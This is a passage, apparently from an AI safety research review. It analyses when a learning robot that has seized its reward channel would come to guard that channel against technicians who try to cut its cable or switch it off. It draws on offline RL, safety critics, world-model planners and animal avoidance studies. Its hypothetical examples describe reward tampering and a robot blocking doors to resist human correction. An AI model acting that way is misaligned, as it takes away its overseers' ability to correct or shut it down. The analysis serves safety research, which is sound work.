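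The constraint applies to the whole future, so an agent can violate it even while taking a recorded action at each step. The imitating agent on the grid takes a recorded action at every step until it reaches the lava, where the data end. A critic that passes the floor value back to earlier steps can help an agent avoid such dead ends several steps in advance.

### What the recordings reveal by stopping

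Although the hopper data contained no falls, the short record of each failed attempt still gave information about falling. In the data from the mediocre hopper, the true score was almost proportional to episode length. An agent that seeks states from which the record continues will therefore stay upright, even without information about what happens after the record stops.

By contrast, episodes of another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, always last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs, so a record's length does not depend on performance. On data that mixed mediocre and expert running, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward but only 46.4 with zeros in its place, below the 67.9 from plain imitation. The data showed many ways to last 1,000 steps, and pessimism gave the agent no reason to choose a good one.

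The variety of the data also matters. When the hopper's records came from many stages of its training, ATAC with zero rewards still lasted about 905 steps but scored only 65.7, compared with 101.5 with the true reward. The agent learned to survive but did much worse at the parts of the task that survival did not require.

The robot with the dial is in the same position as the half-cheetah. Since the seizure, its record has been one unbroken series of steps, each with a reward of 1. No technician has cut the series short, so the record contains no evidence that technicians are dangerous.

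A shutdown could create such a hint, though probably for a different robot. Suppose an engineer trains a new robot on logs from several robots that had seized their reward channels. Every reward in these logs is 1, but some logs stop just after a technician reaches the cabinet, because the technician switched the robot off. If the logs continue when the robot blocked the door, they have the same pattern as the recordings from the grid. A pessimistic learner could then become motivated to protect its reward channel, even though reward never falls in its training data.

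The logs would also have to be free of misleading gaps. If the recording software restarts at noon every day, the critic will give a low value to whatever usually happens at noon.

### Pessimism about defence

Suppose PEVI's rule were applied in the laboratory with ten-step episodes, a reward that is always 1, no discounting and β = 1. An action that appears 400 times in the data at each step has a penalty of 1/√400, or 0.05, so repeating it for ten steps is worth 10 × (1 − 0.05) = 9.5. If zero is the lowest possible reward, the floor given by Li and colleagues' formula is −11 at the first step and −10 at the second.

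Now a technician comes in at the first step. Where the episode continues, the robot spends the other nine steps in the quiet room, which add 9 × 0.95 = 8.55. The values of guarding and ignoring then depend on what the records contain:

| Visits in the records | Guard | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11 | −11 |
| Four false alarms, all ignored | −11 | 9.05 |
| Four false alarms, all guarded | 9.05 | −11 |
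| 100 guarded, and 400 ignored after which the log stops | 9.45 | −9.05 |

With no visits in its records, the robot values the technician's arrival about 20 below a quiet room. This apparent strong aversion doesn't help the robot choose an action, because guarding and ignoring both get the same floor value. It doesn't help the robot avoid the visit either, because the records contain no step that leads to a technician, so the floor value can't spread back to earlier actions such as leaving the door open.

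The second row is worse for the robot. After four harmless visits, ignoring the technician is a familiar action with a high value, so the robot will ignore the next technician however dangerous that technician is. Guarding might be perfectly safe, but the algorithm gives it the floor value solely because the robot has never tried it. Pessimism therefore discourages untried defences as much as untried risks. A robot that happened to guard during the same four visits would prefer guarding.

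The last row is the only case where the robot's preference for guarding reflects what technicians do. That case requires records of both responses, with logs that stop after one and continue after the other. The pinned rewards don't contribute to the difference.

A new chair in the room would also get −11, so the low value for a technician reflects only novelty. The hopper experiments included no harmless novelty as a control. It would hardly have mattered there, since most unrecorded positions of a one-legged robot probably end in a fall, but it would matter in a laboratory, where most unfamiliar sights are harmless.

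### Ordinary critics can overrate what they have not tried

A robot that learns while it runs usually has no rule that lowers the value of unfamiliar actions. Its critic may even tend to raise their value, because its training targets include its own estimates for actions the robot may never have tried. Even fitted-Q evaluation, the basic method Jiang and Xie describe, uses such targets.

Q-learning systematically overestimates values because it uses the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's estimate of each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the fourth, so it averages 10.5. With five such actions, the average rises to about 10.94. The more actions a critic has poor estimates for, the more likely at least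 one of them looks too good.

The error can also accumulate over time. If every state has two actions with errors of this kind, and the critic never manages to remove them, the average overestimate b has to satisfy

b = γ(b + 0.5)

With γ at 0.9, b is 4.5, so the critic would value a steady reward of 1 at about 14.5 instead of 10. This is a deliberately bad case, because an agent that acts on its estimates will try the overrated actions and correct its estimates, as Fujimoto and colleagues pointed out.

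After the seizure, the robot can make these corrections in the quiet room, where it can try every available action. It can't try responses to a technician until one comes. It might then estimate 12 for guarding and 9 for ignoring, or the reverse, and neither pair would reflect anything about technicians. Capping the critic's output at 10, the highest possible return, would prevent the 12, but the order of the estimates would still be arbitrary.

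Still, overestimation has one advantage for a robot that needs a defence. If guarding has an estimate of 12, the robot will guard at the first visit. If guarding works, its estimate moves towards 10, which is still above the 9 for ignoring, so the robot continues to guard. A pessimistic robot with a history of ignored false alarms would never discover that guarding works. But overestimation will just as easily make the robot try something disastrous, and after a permanent cut-off it can't learn from the mistake.

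### Safety critics

Some designers train a separate critic to predict failure instead of relying on the reward. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, call this a safety critic. It estimates the probability that a given action will lead to a failure later on, with distant failures discounted:

Q_safe(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ_safe × the average of Q_safe(s′, a′)

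With γ_safe at 0.9, an action that leads to certain failure three steps later has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The designers only need a signal that marks a failure, such as a robot lying on the floor, when it happens. They don't have to specify in advance which situations are risky.

Training has two phases. In the first, the agent practises in an environment where failures do little harm, such as a simulation, and the safety critic learns from those failures. In the second, the agent learns a new task, and the method rules out any action whose estimated probability of failure exceeds a threshold. This is stricter than the fear penalty of Lipton and colleagues, which lowers an action's value but leaves the action available.

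Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a walking four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand that handles objects. While learning new tasks, their agents had substantially fewer accidents, such as falls and dropped objects, than agents trained with standard methods or earlier safe ones, and they learned faster. The new tasks could differ from the old ones in their rewards and in how the world responded to actions, but they had the same states, actions and definition of failure.

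A safety critic would be well suited to remaining useful after a seizure. Suppose the robot had trained one beforehand, with every loss of reward caused by a technician marked as a failure. The seizure changes the reward but not the technicians or the definition of failure. In Srinivasan and colleagues' pseudocode, the second phase updates the policy but not the safety critic, so a long period of pinned reward would not erase what the critic had learned. If it estimated the probability of failure at 0.45 for ignoring a technician and 0.05 for guarding, a threshold of 0.1 would permit guarding but not ignoring the technician.

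This protective motivation would come entirely from earlier failures. Srinivasan and colleagues say that a safety critic has to explore unsafe states and actions in the first phase if it is to prevent failures in the second. This is because, if the data contain no failure, every target in the formula is 0.9 times another of the critic's own estimates, so the estimates shrink towards 0 in the states it visits. A safety critic trained only on data from after the seizure would therefore come to rate everything the robot does as perfectly safe, much as the ordinary critic comes to give everything a value of 10.

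Even with failures in its data, a critic can misjudge an action, because its estimate also depends on what the agent does next. Early in training, an agent acts almost at random. It may take a careful step and then a reckless one that ends in a fall, and a critic that learns from such data will rate the careful step as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the safety critic on episodes in which the critic has already ruled out the riskiest actions. Similarly, if the robot tried guarding early in training but failed because it then rolled away from the door, the critic could rate guarding as useless.

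### Learning limits from safe data

An agent can learn what to avoid from safe behaviour alone under two conditions, according to a corollary of Li and colleagues' theorem. The data must cover only safe states, and at least one safe policy must be able to stay within those states. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will then, with high probability, visit only safe states. It needs no penalty for unsafe states because it avoids everything outside its data.

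Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated tasks in which a small robot or car has to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles without breaking safety rules. They deleted every recorded step that broke a rule and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. For comparison, they took the best result on each task from a set of methods designed for safety, which could also learn from the violations. ATAC stayed within the violation limit on nine tasks (exactly at the limit on one), PSPI on six, and the best of the safety methods on seven.

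The result is impressive for algorithms that had no examples of unsafe behaviour. But the benchmark permitted a total violation cost of about 34, and ATAC incurred about half of that even on its safest task. On the circle tasks, its cost was about 3 to 6 times the limit. The specialized methods also did poorly on most of these tasks, but the theorem's guarantee was evidently far from complete in practice. Each result is based on only three training runs.

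The method also relies on someone who already knows what is unsafe. Li and colleagues could filter the data because the benchmark labels every violation. In other applications a human supervisor might stop the agent before it does harm. Nobody has filtered the robot's pinned data in this way, and they may well include moments when the robot was in danger but lost no reward, such as when a technician stood at the cabinet and then decided to leave. A pessimistic critic would include these moments in the safe region.

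Even with perfectly filtered data, the agent learns only what is familiar and cannot tell which unfamiliar things are dangerous. Li and colleagues see a practical benefit in this, because collecting data on some failures, such as harm to patients, would be unethical. An agent that learns to treat patients only in familiar ways may be quite safe. The robot's problem is different because the unfamiliar situation arises without the robot choosing it, and the robot may have no familiar action that prevents it.

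### Which features a critic learns to value

When a technician comes in, an ordinary neural critic has to generalize, and the features it has linked to reward may not be the ones that cause reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else gives any reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

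They then examined the critic separately, comparing its estimates with and without a visible coin across 950 images from different parts of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference anywhere.

This is probably the closest experimental parallel to the robot's critic and a threat it has never seen. In training, the agent found a coin every time it reached the end of a level. Without the coin, reaching the end gives no reward, but the critic's estimate for it remained as high as before. Similarly, the robot's critic may link the pinned reward to the sight of the cabinet or the room, and keep its estimate at 10 while a technician turns the dial.

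The parallel is imperfect because the missing coin removes a future reward without any visible sign of danger. A technician would be something new in the critic's input, which could raise or lower its value estimate. The experiment also measured state values in a single game, so it provides no evidence about how a critic would rank two possible responses to a threat.

Although the critic had come to value the end wall, the actor had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, so that the character could run through it. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be. If the actor had followed these values, it would have stopped there or turned back, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

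The experiments on forgetting showed that an actor can lose a behaviour that the critic still values. Conversely, a robot with a separate actor might block the door out of habit from its earlier work, even though the critic rates every state the same. An experimenter would have to record the critic's estimates and the robot's actions separately, because they may disagree.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it had mostly learned the colour and not the shape. Similarly, a robot that once lost reward to technicians in blue overalls might react to a cleaner in blue and ignore a technician in grey carrying a screwdriver.

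An agent can also keep a habit after it stops being useful. In a game where only opening chests brought reward, an agent trained with few keys and many chests learned to collect every key. When keys were plentiful, it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. If keeping technicians away had helped the robot earn reward before the seizure, it might keep doing so afterwards, whether or not this still protected anything. This would be generalization from earlier experience and would not depend on the pinned reward.

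When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the CoinRun agent was much less likely to run past the coin in testing. In those levels the agent could reach the far end and find no reward there, a mild form of failure. So a critic may not need many failures if they separate the true source of reward from whatever usually accompanies it. But those levels were spread throughout training, whereas the robot's failures would all have come before a long period without any.

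*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses cases in which such informative situations are rare. It proves that an agent trained to approximately maximize its average return can pursue the wrong goal, while an agent trained to minimize its largest expected regret does not. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. In grid worlds, agents trained on randomly varied levels learned the wrong goal. Current regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the policy that minimizes the largest expected regret.

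In the harmful laboratory, ignoring a technician is worth 5.5 and guarding is worth 10. If a technician appears in one of every 1,000 training episodes, a robot that always ignores technicians loses 4.5 in that episode but only 0.0045 per episode on average. Training for the average could miss such a small loss, whereas training for the largest regret would concentrate on it. A designer could use the second method to teach a robot about rare threats before deployment, or to teach it to leave technicians alone, by choosing which behavior the training reward favors. But the method needs training episodes that include technicians, and a robot alone with its pinned reward has no such episodes.

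## Experiments and arguments on planning with a learned world model

A critic that was never trained on a fall in reward must extrapolate to value a technician's visit. A planner may avoid this if its world model can predict that the technician will walk to the cabinet and cut the reward cable, and its reward model can predict the loss of reward that follows. But a learned reward model depends on its data just as a critic does.

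### The parts of a learned planner

Most of the relevant experiments use MuZero, PlaNet or Dreamer. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) explains that MuZero compresses past observations into a hidden state. A learned model takes this state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A critic estimates the return from any hidden state. Before each action, MuZero searches through possible action sequences, up to five steps deep on Atari video games. It adds the predicted rewards along a sequence to the critic's estimate of the return after the last step.

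Dreamer does most of its planning in advance. According to *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025), its model predicts future observations in compressed form, the rewards, and whether the episode will continue. An actor and a critic then learn from sequences the model generates. PlaNet, which has no critic, tries many action sequences in its model and chooses among them by their predicted rewards.

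*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) also points out that PlaNet and Dreamer train their models to predict the future as accurately as possible, whereas MuZero's model only has to be useful for the task. This difference could matter after a seizure. Once every reward is 1 and every return is 10, MuZero can predict both perfectly with a hidden state that leaves out the technician. Dreamer also trains its model to reconstruct the camera images, so it is more likely to keep track of who is in the room.

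### Three imagined steps

Suppose a technician has come to cut the cable. Let γ be 0.9 and the pinned reward 1. If the robot ignores the technician, it receives 1 now and nothing afterwards. If it guards the cabinet, the technician leaves and the reward continues. The robot plans three steps ahead, and its model predicts all these movements correctly.

Its reward model, however, has trained only on pinned reward. It predicts 1 for each imagined step, including the two after the cut:

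1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.71

The critic then assigns the last imagined state a value of 10, as it has learned to do for every state, and three steps of discounting reduce this to 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. Ignoring the technician therefore scores 2.71 + 7.29 = 10, the same as guarding, so the robot has no preference for preventing the cut even though it foresees it.

If the reward model and the critic both tied reward to the cable, ignoring the technician would score 1. The table also shows the result if only one of them did.

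| Reward model | Critic | Three steps | Afterwards | Total for ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 1 | Always predicts 10 | 2.71 | 7.29 | 10 |
| Correct | Always predicts 10 | 1 | 7.29 | 8.29 |
| Always predicts 1 | Correct | 2.71 | 0 | 2.71 |
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Guarding scores 10 in every row, so the robot would guard if either part were correct. Its estimate for ignoring only has to fall below 10, so it doesn't need an accurate estimate of the loss. But the pinned data don't correct either part.

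The first row assumes that the reward model predicts the same constant reward for a cut cable, which it has never seen. A neural network might predict something else, just as an untrained critic might. Kang and colleagues found that networks tend to fall back on the best constant prediction, which makes 1 the most plausible default.

A shutdown also requires predicting whether the episode continues. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that Dreamer trains this predictor on a target of 0 for final steps and 0.999 for all others. A robot that has run without a break since the seizure has no recent example of a 0, so it could simulate the technician switching it off and still count the rewards it predicts for later steps.

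### Linking reward to the cable

In the pinned data, the cause of the reward never varies separately from the things that merely accompany it. For example, a linear reward model might have three features that always equal 1 in that data: a constant, an intact cable and a lit ceiling lamp. If the weights start at 0, training raises them equally until they add up to 1, at 1/3 each. The model then predicts that cutting the cable would lower the reward to 2/3, so the robot guards the cable. But the model predicts the same drop if the lamp goes out, so the robot would guard the lamp as well.

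Variation from before the seizure could separate the two. Suppose the lamp once failed during ordinary work and the reward did not change, whereas a loose cable brought the reward down to 0. Leaving the lamp aside, the robot has three kinds of record:

| Cable | Dial | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | Ordinary setting | 0.2 |
| Loose | Ordinary setting | 0 |
| Connected | Maximum | 1 |

A reward model that adds separate contributions, 0.2 for the cable and 0.8 for the dial, fits all three records. If the technician cuts the cable while the dial is at its maximum, this model predicts a reward of 0.8. A model that multiplies the dial setting by the state of the cable fits the records equally well but predicts 0. Either model would make the robot guard the cable, but the additive one predicts only a fifth of the loss. To predict the full loss, the reward model must represent reward as the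 output of a device that stops working when one part breaks. The three records do not establish this, so it has to come from the model's structure or from wider knowledge of machines, such as a language model might supply.

Designers can also protect a reward model from the pinned data. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes an agent based on DreamerV3 that freezes its reward predictor after pre-training and then updates only its predictions of how the world changes. A robot built this way would keep whatever it had learned about loose cables, but it would never learn that the turned dial gives a reward of 1. It would keep scoring plans by the old reward for sorted parts, so it would have little reason to protect the dial.

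How a planner scores outcomes can matter more than how precisely it predicts them. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), an agent compares two candidate policies by running both in a model and scoring the results with a frozen evaluator. On a simulated box-moving task, the model was a small network trained on 50 episodes of random actions, yet the agent avoided reward hacking and performed as well as it did with the true environment. According to the paper, rough predictions are enough if the evaluator ranks hacking below the alternative. This result comes from a single simple task. The robot with pinned reward has the reverse problem, because its evaluator ranks every outcome equally even if its predictions are excellent.

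### Tests of local change

If the robot saw a cable cut somewhere else and lost reward there, would it then protect its own cable? Van Seijen and colleagues devised a test of this general ability, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). Like the rat-in-the-maze example, it changes the reward in one place and checks behaviour elsewhere.

The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. In the first phase, the agent trains everywhere, with a reward of 4 at T1 and 2 at T2, and learns to head for T1 from most places. The reward at T1 then drops to 1. In the second phase, the agent starts every episode in a zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it observes the lower reward but not the rest of the environment. In the third phase, it trains everywhere again, and the researchers regularly place it about midway between the goals to see whether it now heads for T2. An agent with an accurate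 model and thorough planning should head for T2 from the start of this phase, while an agent that only stores action values has to relearn the route.

The score, LoCA regret, measures how much training the agent still needs:

regret = Σ (1 − f) × Δ

Here f is the fraction of test episodes in which the agent reaches T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. In a small grid world, a planner that recalculated all its values had a regret of 0, even when irrelevant features slowed its learning. A planner with the same kind of model had a regret of about 1,700 when it updated only the value of the current state. Sarsa(λ), which passes credit back over many steps, had a regret of about 14,900, and Q-learning had about 39,500.

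The test of MuZero used a task in which an underpowered cart has to climb a hill. MuZero's best regret was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). It therefore transferred some of what it had learned, but it fell short of ideal planning, even though the task is much simpler than the Atari games at which it excels. PlaNet could not learn the hill task well enough to receive a score, probably because reaching a goal took 80 to 120 steps.

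Van Seijen and colleagues suspected that MuZero's predictions depended too much on its usual behaviour. In the grid world, a model that predicted one step ahead had a regret of about 1,700, while a model that predicted five steps ahead in one jump had a regret of about 34,800. The five-step model takes only the first action as input and learns what normally follows it. Similarly, if a robot had always guarded its cabinet, its model might predict a quiet room five steps after every visit, whether or not the robot guards the cabinet this time.

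Another explanation from Wan and colleagues is that MuZero trains its critic on past sequences, using target values it stored when it first experienced them. New information about T1 doesn't change the stored targets for distant states, so the critic can keep leading the agent to T1.

They also simplified the test. An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible return in both of the first two phases when tested across the whole environment. PlaNet and DreamerV2 had to move a jointed arm to one of two targets using camera images. Both learned the first phase and failed the second. When the agents kept their old data, the reward model overestimated the reward at T1. When the researchers cleared the replay buffer at the start of the second phase and refilled it with 50 random episodes, the estimate for T1 became correct, but the estimates everywhere else became completely wrong.

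This second result is the closest experimental evidence for the flaw in the three-step example. A robot that has seized its channel also spends a long time in one part of its environment with one level of reward, and its reward model could lose what it had learned about other places. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, expect such a model to drift towards the reward that dominates its recent data. A seizure would increase this drift, because the buffer might eventually contain no other reward.

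### Agents that pass the test

Deep world models can avoid these failures. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) gave PlaNet and DreamerV2 a replay buffer that removes old data only when it is close to new data. Both agents then passed the test on the arm task. With a large ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 had estimated the reward at T1 as about 2.5 instead of 1, and with a small one it had forgotten the reward at T2. Local forgetting corrected the estimate at T1 without making the agent forget the reward at T2.

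This buffer could keep the robot's records of failures for a very long time. Quiet steps would replace old records of the quiet room but not old records of technicians, so a loss from before the seizure might stay in the buffer indefinitely. False alarms would replace those technician records one by one. However, the method treats two states as neighbours if few actions separate them, and a technician can appear in the doorway of a quiet room within a single step. If the method counted the two scenes as neighbours, quiet steps would erase the records of old failures too.

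Alver and colleagues gave each region of the environment its own reward predictor and updated only the one whose reward had changed. Their versions of PlaNet and Dreamer also passed, and adapted faster than those with local forgetting. The agents identified the regions by grouping states with similar rewards. If they grouped states after a seizure, the constant reward would leave every state in one group, and the separate predictors would offer no protection.

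Passing LoCA shows that an agent can use a loss it has observed in one place to change its behaviour in others, but not that it would expect a loss it has never observed. A robot that could pass might learn to defend its cable after losing reward when the cable was cut in another room, but without that experience it would have no loss to transfer.

More recent evidence is mainly indirect, because the experiments change the environment's dynamics rather than the source of reward. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, tested DreamerV3 on a simulated walking robot and abruptly doubled gravity. An agent that kept training on all its data remained stuck at an average return of 256, while one that discarded most of its old data reached 459. After a smaller increase in gravity, keeping all the data worked better, with a return of about 900 compared with 716. The tests used only three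 runs per condition, all starting from the same trained agent.

Yang's method detects a change when the model's predictions of movement get worse, and then deletes old records. Turning a dial changes the reward and hardly anything else, so the detector would probably not respond. If a seizure did trigger it, the robot would lose its records of failure within about 10,000 steps.

The same limitation applies to robots in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026). A model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a single change in its dynamics and 40,000 to move from simulation to reality, but the paper leaves changes in reward to future work. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews evidence that DreamerV3 substantially forgets earlier Atari games when it has limited replay memory. The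 review concludes that existing tests do not establish whether a continually learning agent can update outdated knowledge and keep what still holds. LoCA tests a small version of this ability.

### Byrnes's argument about knowing and wanting

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, argues that an agent can know a plan's outcome without being motivated by it. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he separates a planning agent's world model from the learned estimates that make a plan attractive. A simple rule adjusts those estimates when the actual reward differs from the prediction. The agent can add facts to its world model in other ways, but those facts do not automatically change what it finds attractive.

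Byrnes gives the example of children who learn that eating candy predicts certain rewards in the brain. They may later learn that particular neural signals predict the same rewards, but this doesn't make them want the signals, because candy already predicts the rewards, leaving no prediction error to learn from. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers" and relates it to blocking, the finding that animals learn little about a new signal if an earlier one already predicts the outcome. He also says that he has never taken cocaine and is sure it would produce intense feelings, yet the thought of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent.

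Byrnes uses this argument to explain why an agent might not want to seize its reward channel. It might also explain why an agent wouldn't defend the channel. Suppose a critic has one weight for the room and one for an intact cable, and the robot discovers the cable only after the room's weight has reached 10. The critic already predicts every return correctly, so its error is 0 and the cable's weight stays at 0. The robot can know that its reward travels through the cable and still value a room with a severed cable at 10. If both features had been present from the start with equal starting weights, each weight would have ended at 5, and cutting the cable would have lowered the room's value to 5.

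The argument is less convincing if the critic can also learn from imagined rewards. Byrnes allows that an agent could imagine a sequence of events, notice that its critic and reward model disagree, and adjust one to match the other. Dreamer's critic normally learns from imagined sequences. If its reward model predicts 0 after a cut, the critic can learn that ignoring the technician is worth 1 before anyone touches the cable. But Dreamer would also have to imagine a visit, which a model trained on an empty room may never do. And if the reward model still predicts 1 after a cut, training on imagined sequences only reinforces the critic's value of 10.

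Byrnes argues that an agent considering seizing control of its reward channel would foresee that people will shut it down and undo the change, and would prefer a plan that prevents this. He also suspects that planning would become impossible if the signal by which a brain-like agent judges its thoughts became stuck at a very high level. Together, these claims suggest that the agent would guard against human interference before seizing control, and afterwards do little about any threat it had failed to foresee. An agent that discovered by accident how to control its reward would have made no such preparations.

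### Planning without help from the critic

The opposing view is that an agent's current predictions are enough to make it defend its reward channel. Wei Dai, and Cohen and colleagues, argued this for ideal planners, and PlaNet shows how it could work in a planner with a learned world model. Over three steps, with a correct reward model, a robot scores 2.71 if it guards the channel and 1 if it ignores the technician. It guards the channel because it predicts more reward that way, without a critic first having to learn about technicians.

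This works only if the plan extends as far as the loss. If the technician is ten steps from the cable, a five-step search like MuZero's ends before the cut, so only the critic's estimate can reflect it. By the time the cut is within five steps, the technician may be too close to stop. Wan and colleagues had PlaNet plan 50 steps ahead, which would include the cut.

The two views are closer than they seem, because Byrnes counts the reward model among the learned parts too. Both accept that the agent acts on its predictions of reward. They differ on whether a fact such as "the cable carries the signal" changes those predictions without a loss to teach it. The answer probably depends on the design:

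| Design | How it scores an imagined future | Which view fits |
|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction with a critic | Critic's value of the predicted state | Byrnes's |
| MuZero | A few predicted rewards, then the critic | The opposing view for near threats, Byrnes's for distant ones |
| PlaNet | Predicted rewards only | The opposing view, if the reward model includes the cable |
| Dreamer | Actor and critic trained beforehand on imagined sequences | The opposing view if those sequences include visits and losses, otherwise Byrnes's |

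*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) applies the first design to agents that carry out tasks in text-based environments. During training, a policy proposes several actions, a world model predicts the next observation for each distinct one, and a critic values the resulting state. In one of the two environments, the observations never show that an episode has ended, so every score comes from the critic. If such a critic valued a state with a cut cable as highly as one with an intact cable, predicting the cut perfectly would not change the agent's choice.

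An experimenter could separate the two explanations in MuZero by making the critic return the same number for every state during the search. If the agent still guarded the cable, its predicted rewards would be enough to explain the choice. If it stopped, its preference for guarding must have depended on the critic.

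## Animal studies of guarding against losses rarely or never suffered

An animal that leaves a box whenever a warning light comes on gets no shocks, and it never finds out whether it would still be shocked if it stayed. Its recent experience resembles the robot's after the seizure. Some animals nevertheless keep leaving for a very long time.

### Avoidance after the last shock

In a typical experiment, a light or tone warns of a shock, which the animal can prevent by moving to another compartment or pressing a lever. Solomon, Kamin and Wynne reported in 1953 that dogs kept avoiding a shock long after the experimenters had switched it off. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* cites Solomon's work on the question of what maintains such a response without an occasional shock.

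A dog that lifts its leg at a warning signal cancels the shock that would have followed. Early psychologists had treated this avoidance as a reflex, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs, but *Avoidance learning* (2015) points out that the outcome depends on what the dog does. This suggests that the absence of a shock rewards the response. However, shocks are absent almost all the time, which troubled early learning theorists, according to *Safety out of control* (2016).

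The psychologist O. H. Mowrer explained avoidance with a two-factor theory. The animal first learns to fear the signal, and then relief from the fear reinforces whatever action ends it. One difficulty is that the fear should fade once the shocks stop, and the relief and the avoidance should fade with it. Another difficulty, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, is that animals that avoid strongly do not necessarily look afraid.

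*A temporal difference account of avoidance learning* (Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues, 2008) models avoidance with temporal-difference learning. A later review of the model, *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018), describes an experiment in which rodents kept avoiding a shock that had been switched off. At first the rodents could not escape, and a shock followed a light after about ten seconds. The experimenters then opened the way to a safe compartment and switched the shock off at the same moment. Over the next 20 trials, the rodents jumped across sooner and sooner. They kept jumping early for many more trials, and did not stay past the time when the shock used to come until after about 270 trials.

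No jump in this experiment prevented a shock. The rodents learned to jump after the shocks had stopped, from values they had acquired when they could do nothing to prevent them. A robot that had lost reward to technicians before it could guard its reward channel might therefore learn to guard it later, during false alarms.

### How a critic keeps avoidance going

Suppose an agent has a critic and a separate actor. The light leads to a late state, just before the shock is due. The shock gives a reward of −10 and ends the trial. With γ at 0.9, the late state is worth −10, the light −9 and the safe compartment 0.

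The shock is now off and the agent jumps as soon as the light comes on. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − (−9) = +9, so the actor becomes more likely to jump. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic raises the value of the light by a tenth of the way to 0 at each jump:

| Jumps since the shock ended | Value of the light | Value of the late state | Error at the next jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −10 | +9 |
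| 20 | −1.1 | −10 | +1.1 |
| 50 | −0.05 | −10 | +0.05 |

After 50 jumps the light is almost neutral, which would explain why an animal can avoid without looking afraid. The prediction error is also near zero, so the actor's preference for jumping stays about the same. Mowrer's theory implies that the response weakens once jumping no longer brings relief, but in this model it only stops getting stronger. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* (2014) notes that actor-critic models contain parts of the two-factor theory, because the critic learns the signal's value and the actor learns the response.

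The late state keeps its value of −10 because the agent never enters it. If the agent hesitates once after 50 jumps, the error on entering the late state is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.05, or about −9. This error makes the actor less likely to wait and lowers the value of the light back to about −0.9, so the next jump brings relief again without a new shock. The hesitation also starts to correct the critic, because no shock occurs in the late state and its value rises from −10 to −9. About seven hesitations would halve the original value.

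In a deep network, the late state's value could also drift without a visit, as the old shocks drop out of the training data.

The rodents eventually stopped in this way. They sometimes jumped a little late, learned that the extra seconds were harmless, and so jumped later still. In exposure with response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients speed up this process by entering a feared situation without doing what they normally do to prevent harm. Moutoussis and colleagues simulated this by making the jump unavailable while the shock stayed off. Their agent had to pass through every feared state, and those states lost part of their negative value. In the example above, ten such trials would raise the late state's value from −10 to about −3.5. The values do not have to return to zero, because an agent that lingers more often will learn the rest from its own experience.

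An experimenter could do the same to the robot by locking its wheels while harmless technicians come and go. But jumping takes a little effort, which can weaken the actor's habit once the fear has gone. Guarding doesn't reduce the robot's pinned reward, so its habit could outlast both the danger and the low value that produced it.

### Can a fear grow without new losses?

Moutoussis and colleagues doubt that avoidance alone explains anxiety disorders, because human fears often do not fade as the rodents' did, and some grow. Bayesian updating cannot make a fear grow without new harm, because each unguarded encounter that turns out well is evidence of safety, as each survived step is for AIXI. If the robot initially considers the laboratory equally likely to be harmless or harmful, a single unguarded false alarm raises the probability that it is harmless to 2/3. A visit during which the robot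 guards successfully leaves that probability at 1/2, so avoidance can keep a belief in danger from fading but cannot strengthen it.

The review hypothesizes that some people do not update in this way because they treat a harmless outcome as a near miss. Gamblers who need a six do something similar when they take a five as a sign that a six is coming. A person who leaves a café unharmed but anxious might likewise conclude that something terrible almost happened. The review proposes experiments to test this hypothesis.

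A temporal-difference critic can temporarily show the same effect. The doorway, for example, lost value during the technician's first near misses with the dial, though this depended on earlier losses.

### Scrub-jays that had been thieves

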